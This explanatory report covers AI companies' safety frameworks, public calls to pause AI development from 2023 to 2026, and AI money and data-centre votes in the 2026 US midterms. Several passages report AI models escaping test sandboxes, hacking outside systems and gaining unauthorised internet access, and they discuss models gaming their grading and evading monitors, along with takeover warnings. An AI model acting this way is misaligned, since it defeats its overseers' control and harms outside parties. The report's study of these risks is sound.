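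Mowshowitz's prediction was wrong in this case, because Anthropic didn't redefine the threshold to escape it. Karnofsky's side can claim this as a success for the new policy, since a company finds it easier to admit reaching a threshold when it doesn't have to stop. But the admission also had weaker consequences than it would have had under the old policy, which required security against state-backed thieves at roughly this level of capability and implied a pause if that security wasn't ready. Version 3.4 instead commits Anthropic to research on extreme security, records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and a published report with at least one outside reviewer. In its filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

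Anthropic let METR interview its researchers and see scores for unreleased models, but it redacted much of what METR found, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. Under a later agreement, six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can ask them to redact information in categories fixed in advance but cannot stop them from publishing, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. This access has increased METR's influence, although its original proposal has lost its strictest part.

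### Models and safeguards that changed

The best-documented effect of a framework is on protection against biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for models past a certain capability threshold. In October 2024 the company published its plans for these safeguards, including classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. It switched the safeguards on in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers in order to comply. The sequence supports this, since the requirement came before the plan and the plan before the safeguards. OpenAI also added protections in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology under its own framework.

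Some of this would have happened without the framework, since no company wants its chatbot to help someone carry out a massacre, and a few other developers have added similar classifiers. But the framework made the safeguard a condition of release, which gave the teams building it a deadline that commercial managers couldn't easily ignore.

The same episode shows how a builder can adjust its own standard. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that the standard's security half covered. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that a weapon-maker was much more likely to trick a public model than to have an employee steal it. That may well be correct, but a company that changes a requirement a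 week before having to meet it can't expect outsiders to take the reasoning on trust. Anthropic had also relaxed a requirement after an earlier, smaller lapse. In the policy's first year, it ran some tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

The safeguards also had faults that outsiders could not have seen. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. As a result, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk for part of that time. The disclosure supports the use of Risk Reports, since Anthropic would have seemed to be keeping a simple promise to maintain ASL-3 the whole time.

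The roadmap has also produced results. Anthropic set itself the goal of having an internal method for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company judged the goal met on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

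Delays are harder to trace to a framework. When Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms in October 2026, he listed delaying Mythos among the costly choices Anthropic had made for safety. Mythos is best known for finding flaws in software, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company may have delayed the model without any rule requiring it to. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also interrupted frontier work, in one case after a research model gained limited access to the internet. An incident like that gives a company an immediate reason to stop, regardless of the thresholds in its framework.

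## Public warnings and calls to halt development, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training its largest models for at least six months. No leading company agreed. Over the next three years critics published more statements, a widely read forecast and a best-selling book. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had halted some of its training for two weeks, and by the end of November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had each published proposals for slowing the whole industry. This change cannot readily be credited to the critics, because OpenAI stopped only after its own models had got out of hand, and for far less time than the critics had wanted.

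### The letters of 2023

The institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out. According to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024), more than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw existing products.

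TIME observed that the most powerful people at the AI companies had not signed the letter, and that many critics thought its demand implausible. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the Gender Shades audit, and other AI ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and ignored existing misuse of AI, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports.

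OpenAI may have come close to doing what the letter demanded, though nothing suggests that the letter was the reason. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the best argument against the letter by questioning what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, and Paul Christiano relied on a similar one when he defended RLHF. It is less convincing about the other purposes a pause might have served. Legislators and security engineers did not need a deceptive model to start work, and California did not have a law on frontier models until two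 and a half years after the letter.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" (quoted in full in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2024). Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The statement was easier for them to sign than the pause letter because it contained no specific demands.

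Altman's company, OpenAI, had gone further eight days earlier in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that the world might collectively agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. OpenAI also wanted an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. A frontier company was therefore considering a speed limit two months after the pause letter, but it did little about the idea for three years.

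### Summits and safety institutes

Governments responded faster than companies did. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May 2023 and announced an international summit on AI safety on 7 June. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes, which later tested some frontier models before release under voluntary agreements.

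Von der Leyen's speech is unusually direct evidence that a warning reached a decision-maker. But the statement was influential largely because the people building AI had signed it, and Sunak had met three of them before it came out. Critics had asked for a halt, but nobody proposed one at the summit that followed.

The summits did get companies to make commitments. A week before Bletchley, OpenAI (2023) described its planned Preparedness Framework in an update written for the summit. OpenAI published the framework that December, as it noted in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report for the Paris summit.

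By then governments had lost much of their interest in the subject. The organisers in Paris called their meeting an "AI Action Summit", and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both institutes, created when governments were more interested, kept testing models.

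### The verdict of May 2024

On 16 May 2024, the week Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, Axios published *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024). Sutskever had been the last influential leader at OpenAI known to question Altman's push to release AI quickly. People who thought it a crime to slow AI down now controlled much of the industry's money. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was putting billions into his own AI company.

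All of this was true, but it showed only who held power inside the companies that spring. Five days later, sixteen companies made their safety promises in Seoul, and over the next two years California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. The article mentioned that the losing side still had "some footholds in Washington", but it treated them as remnants of its earlier influence and did not mention the state legislatures.

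In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the outlet's 2024 verdict, describing a "historic tipping point" towards a slowdown. The new verdict may prove just as premature. Arguments can take years to affect a law or a company's rules, and a company can abandon a new rule within months, so a judgement made partway through either process mostly reflects the mood at the time. On timing alone, the 2024 verdict has held up fairly well, because the companies have not slowed down much.

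### Stronger demands in 2025

In April 2025, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a fictional story in which a leading company automates its own research during 2027. In one ending the company races on and humanity loses control, and in the other the company slows down in time. *AI 2027* was a forecast and made no demands. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in May that he had read it. His administration still backed an attempt that year to stop states from regulating AI, so Vance's reading it had no visible effect on policy.

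Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called for a treaty to end the development of superintelligence worldwide. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and governments would be ready to bomb any data centre run in breach of the rules.

The Future of Life Institute followed on 22 October with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift the ban only once there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be safe and controllable, and strong public support, according to the text in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but no head of a frontier AI company signed.

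Two weeks later OpenAI warned that superintelligence could be catastrophic. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, quotes its position that nobody should "deploy" such systems without being able to align and control them. The October signatories had objected to *developing* them. A company could follow OpenAI's position and still build a superintelligence for use only in-house, where many of the critics think the danger starts. Within days Microsoft announced a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence", as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reported.

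The closest official response came in September 2026, almost a year after the October statement, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

### The companies' staff join in

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that competition kept any company from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

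The employees who signed the letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Outside critics were also involved. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* lists Encode, a sponsor of both of California's bills, among the letter's supporters.

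Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the letter went about as far as it could while still attracting so many signatures. Soares criticized the letter as "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Kokotajlo was more encouraged and raised his published estimates of the chance that the world would choose wisely.

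### Why OpenAI stopped training

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped their isolated environment and hacked into other companies. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and each covered only part of the company's work.

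The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was reacting to a frightening accident. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause training. The September pause followed even more directly from a containment failure. Jaspreet Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed only after adding safeguards and cutting frontier training off from the internet.

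OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to similar incidents. OpenAI had already deactivated and locked away the prototype involved in July, and an ordinary software company might then have carried on. OpenAI also paused training on other models, which it meant to release. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests too, though less dramatically. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* draws an even sharper contrast with Meta.

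Years of argument help explain the difference. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI attributed the August pause to the July breach and to a preliminary finding that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Such thresholds go back to METR's 2023 proposal. Outside experts were already saying in July that OpenAI might have crossed the "Critical" threshold and should keep its promise to pause. Altman defended the pause in the same terms, writing that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities got ahead of safety.

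The critics' arguments also reached OpenAI through its employees. About 350 of them had signed the July letter, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Researchers' scarcity gives them influence, but they will use it to press for caution only if they believe the danger is real, and many had spent years reading critics who argued that it was.

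The framework constrained OpenAI only loosely, though. The company was rewriting the framework when it announced the pause, and it decided for itself how long the pause would last.

Fear of regulation is the weakest explanation for the pauses. OpenAI had reason to worry. That summer the Trump administration suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and polls showed that the public wanted AI to slow down. But officials were restricting who could use finished models, so halting an internal training run would not have satisfied them. In September OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and announced its support for four California bills. A company that simply feared regulation would probably not have done that, although one that expected regulation might want to help write it. Politics therefore better explains why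 OpenAI publicised its caution so prominently than why it was cautious.

Most likely, the accidents determined when OpenAI stopped, and earlier arguments had already made stopping an option. The face-recognition companies followed a similar pattern in 2020, when protests determined the timing of a concession that critics had already made familiar. Dated internal messages, like those that came out in Musk's lawsuit, would show whether anyone at OpenAI was proposing a pause before July.

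Anthropic's next decision also counts against the view that only accidents matter. On 30 November Amodei said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company was not responding to a particular incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

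A six-week pause is less substantial if Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year before, as METR had estimated. Even if all work stopped for those six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would allow as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

### A limit on how capable AI may become

The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, made the more ambitious proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and nobody would pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing. Altman admitted in a post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, that this was "not a natural position for me".

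A limit needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one eight days earlier. Language models predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Researchers can give a model *N* tokens it has never seen and compute

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct next token)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower *L* means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power *L*, so companies can track either number.

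GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's test, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began solving long-standing problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, at around 50%, but does not know what they will be. This uncertainty is a reason to set a limit there, but it also makes it hard to say which safeguards a company would need before passing that limit.

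Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the disclosure but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because it describes only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning afterwards can greatly improve a model without changing its score on the measure. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an account of the reply on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index.

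| Model | Prediction score *L* (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a more capable model. Kaplan added that companies could game the measure, and that limiting the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue high scores even if the scoring is flawed.

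The pause letter would have had the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute had explained its demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's models barely improved on perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while becoming far more useful. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's vetoed bill. Critics and legislators had been trying to regulate size, but much of the progress came from other sources.

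Altman and Brockman said that companies should use perplexity alongside other tests, so Kaplan's objection doesn't defeat their proposal. Kaplan would combine general benchmarks with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He would also add outside auditors stationed at the company and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

A few weeks earlier, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano had said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Unlike most of the earlier warnings, his has a date by which people can check it. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. As a pioneer of RLHF, he was describing a danger in a tradition he helped to start.

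### Adopting the critics' ideas or redefining them

By late 2026 the builders had adopted much of the critics' description of the danger, making statements that would have gotten them labeled "doomers" in 2024. Amodei wrote that a more capable group of misaligned agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

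They also adopted the idea that outsiders should be able to inspect a company from within. On 12 September, Amodei and Altman both promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Mowshowitz judges that neither company has fully kept this promise, because both have trade secrets to protect.

The builders, however, changed the call to stop into one for "pacing", which Amodei says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The October 2025 signatories wanted scientists and the public to decide when development could resume. Altman and Brockman say society must ultimately answer the question, but the limits they propose would be standards shared among AI developers, who would also have to interpret them. OpenAI is partly returning to its own idea, since it suggested a limit on yearly growth in May 2023.

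People can change a demand for good reasons, not just to dodge it. If China ignored a total halt, an authoritarian state could end up in the lead, which is Amodei's main objection. A limit that companies accept may also do more good than a ban that nobody enacts. It is better to judge a proposal by whether it could stop a company that wanted to continue. Amodei's principles for legislation would meet that standard because they would let the government block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

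Several critics doubt that even this is enough, or that Anthropic will fight for it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* collects their replies. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought the waiting periods were too short to keep progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, warned of "safety-washing", since nobody can reliably tell which models are dangerous and a failed inspection system would still approve models. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI liked the essay but pointed out that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, a weak one that it had helped to write.

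### Whether shaming hurts the careful companies first

Public criticism works through employees, recruits, customers and the press, and some companies are much more exposed to pressure from these groups than others. Mowshowitz quotes a count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the July letter, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. Hardly anyone at SpaceX, which owns xAI, seems to have signed. Akshita Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that two Anthropic researchers resigned over safety shortly before Amodei's September essay. Careful companies also publish more about their own failures, which gives critics more to quote. If shaming slows Anthropic by three months and doesn't slow xAI, the company that cares less about safety may take the lead, and other companies may learn to disclose less.

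The most careful company in a group may still not be careful enough. Anthropic and OpenAI also train the most capable models, so exempting them from pressure would remove it where a mistake could do the most harm. And when one company makes a concession, others may follow, as when Altman matched Amodei's promise about evaluators within hours.

That answer is only partly convincing. Musk also declared that "Dario is right", but agreeing in a post didn't commit him to anything. Shame alone is unlikely to move a company whose staff and customers don't mind, whereas a law would bind his company too. OpenAI complained that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and used that to argue for shared standards, so pressure on a careful company can make it an ally for rules that also cover its rivals. To find out whether it has, Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong federal bill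 that Amodei's essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

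## Election spending and opposition to data centres in the United States

Whether Congress passes a strong federal bill on AI depends partly on who sits in it. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, AI companies, their executives and their investors funded campaigns on both sides of that question. On election day, about 40 towns and counties also voted on whether to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Local opponents had little money but won almost every vote.

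### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. It can't give money to a candidate or plan its advertising with the campaign, and it has to name its donors. Non-profits can pay for some political advertising without naming their donors, so large donors often set up both.

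Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. The network wants a single, light set of national rules that overrides state laws. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes the network as a main super PAC, one affiliate for each party, and a non-profit for issue advertising.

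Public First started a few months later to oppose it and campaigns for stricter safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First with Chris Stewart, a Republican. Its non-profit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News examined the two networks after the June primaries. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's donation on elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because the non-profit can use Anthropic's money for lobbying and put more of its other donations into campaigns.

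Published totals for the two networks differ widely. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the network's main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, according to HR NEWS. Pledges and gifts to the non-profit may explain much of the gap. Some pledges were never paid, including a planned $25 million that Brockman withdrew after OpenAI's employees protested, according to NDTV Profit.

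Estimates of spending vary just as much. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) reports that industry groups spent $27.9 million over the whole campaign and groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million. The lower figures probably cover only spending for or against candidates for Congress, which super PACs must report. The higher ones probably also include issue advertising and spending on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on a candidate for governor of Florida. On either count, the side that wanted regulation spent more.

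Neither network was among the biggest spenders of the year. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million.

### Why win rates mislead

NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 candidates for Congress backed by Leading the Future won (85%), with two races still undecided, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't mean its money worked better, because the effect of the money depends on how many of the same candidates would have won without it.

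Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. Without spending anything, it can expect

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8 winners

Its record would look excellent even though it had no influence. Another group might back five candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 12 who each have a 40% chance. It could expect about 9.7 winners without spending anything. These odds are invented, but they show that both networks could have achieved their results without changing the outcome of any race.

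Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. It makes sense to spend money in safe seats because the party primary decides who holds them. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries because it thought money would do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

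Counting primary wins has the same flaw if a group backs candidates who were already likely to win. In *Election results*, Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, examined 88 seats where AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had spent money in primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of those seats (91%), but only 72% of their money went to the winning side, so they evidently lost some of their most expensive races. White also separates close races from those with a likely winner, which is a much better basis for judging influence than a single win rate.

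The most money spent on a close race in the general election was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The AI industry's money wasn't enough to keep Graham in office, but it is much less clear that it hurt her, because Republicans lost across the country that night.

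The record of Fairshake, which Leading the Future took as its model, shows the risk of reading too much into one election result. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and many people credited it with his defeat. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million in 2026 to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and that he won. The national mood differed greatly between the two years and probably mattered more than the money in both elections.

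Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee that the candidate will support the donors' policies. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed in Florida, later supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. The network also spent $200,000 on a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Public First backed some candidates with much clearer records, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law and will now sit in the House of Representatives.

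Leading the Future has an easier task in Congress, however. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. The group can therefore lose many races and still help block a law.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent most heavily on a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores was running for Congress. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, hoping to warn other politicians against regulating AI. Its ads attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, among other things. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, groups that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million on his behalf, including more than $13 million from Public First's network. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026, with 35% of the vote to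 Lasher's 39% when most votes had been counted.

The AI money was only part of the outside spending in the race. Bores's side spent more than twice as much of it and he still lost, but Lasher also had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Adding Leading the Future's $8 million brings the outside money on Lasher's side to at least $18 million, nearly as much as Bores had. Governor Kathy Hochul supported Lasher too, as did Jerry Nadler, the district's sitting congressman, who had represented New York districts for more than 30 years.

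The attack may even have helped Bores. He was far from the front of the field when Leading the Future singled him out in November 2025 (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*), and the publicity boosted his campaign. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% that month to 31% on the eve of the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, as the other candidates' chances fell. Bores also received millions of dollars in support during those months, so nobody can tell how much of his rise came from being attacked.

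Polls don't show whether Leading the Future's ads decided the race. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that each network gave the publication a survey in which its own ads seemed to be working. Independent polls had Bores nine points behind in April and within four points in May. The final gap was about four points, so the ads would have decided the race if they had moved just over two voters in every hundred from Bores to Lasher, a change too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

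Even if the ads defeated Bores, they did not put an ally of the AI industry in Congress. Lasher had promised to support a national halt to building data centres, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

The race probably affected the donors more. It angered OpenAI's employees, whose protests led Brockman to withdraw his $25 million, and brought new money to groups that favour regulation. A state legislator watching the race might have concluded that an AI bill attracts either $8 million in attack ads or $19 million in support.

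### What voters said about AI

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 23% said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

Other polls seem to show the opposite. In a New York Times/Siena survey, less than 0.5% of people named AI or data centres as the most important issue (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that 1% said AI drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

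Most of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. In the exit poll, voters could call any number of issues crucial, and the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* notes that more of them chose corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement than data centres. In the New York Times survey, people could name any issue, but only one. A voter who ranks data centres seventh among eight concerns may well call them a major factor but would not name them as the most important issue.

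Neither kind of question shows whether an issue changed anyone's vote. A lifelong Democrat who calls data centres crucial would have voted for the Democrat anyway. Many Republicans also disliked data centres, but where the ballot had a separate question on the subject, they could vote against a data centre and still support their party's candidates. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek webinar after the election that places that restricted data centres did not differ much by party.

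In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Shakeel Hashim (2026) concludes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes in the midterms, apart from some local races and ballot measures. The president's party usually loses seats at midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Hashim edits the newsletter Transformer, so he would have had reason to call this an AI election.

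Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) suggests a larger role for AI. The magazine had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were "boosters". But Republicans were on average much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, and Republicans in general had a terrible year. To isolate the effect of AI, Newsweek would have to compare the defeated members with Republicans in similar seats who held different views on AI.

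The best case that data centres mattered comes from Ohio. Sherrod Brown's campaign called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and the Republicans' own Senate committee had warned that the issue was hurting Husted. Brown won by about five points, so data centres would have decided the race if they moved one voter in 40 from Husted to Brown. Brown's campaign also had reason to link data centres to household costs. Some voters who told pollsters they voted on the cost of living may have been thinking of electricity bills they blamed on data centres, in which case the 1% figure is too low.

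Politicians behaved as if the issue mattered. According to ynet, 659 Democratic election ads mentioned data centres in this election cycle, compared with none between 2020 and 2024. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but he announced before the election that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Public opposition had therefore affected policy in Texas before the vote, though the campaign group Public Citizen found that the state kept issuing some permits after Abbott's announcement.

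### Opposition to data centres

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres in November. They approved 27 that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it, by Mills's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers give slightly different totals, such as the Center for AI Safety's count of 44 defeats for the industry out of 45.

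Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. It traces the movement largely to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged Musk's xAI over pollution from its data centre. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80% of voters backed restrictions. But opposition extends well beyond environmental justice groups. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), a professor who studied opinion in Ohio said that worries about electricity bills and the power grid were about as common in cities as in suburbs and farming areas.

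Residents also object to noise, heavy water use and the loss of farmland. Some see no benefit for themselves. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. When he explained that data centres support services such as Netflix, they answered that those services already worked fine.

Many of the new rules are narrower than a ban. According to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the most common type limits a data centre's electricity demand, typically to 25 megawatts, and some restrictions expire after a set period, such as 180 days. Others are strict. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), a Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

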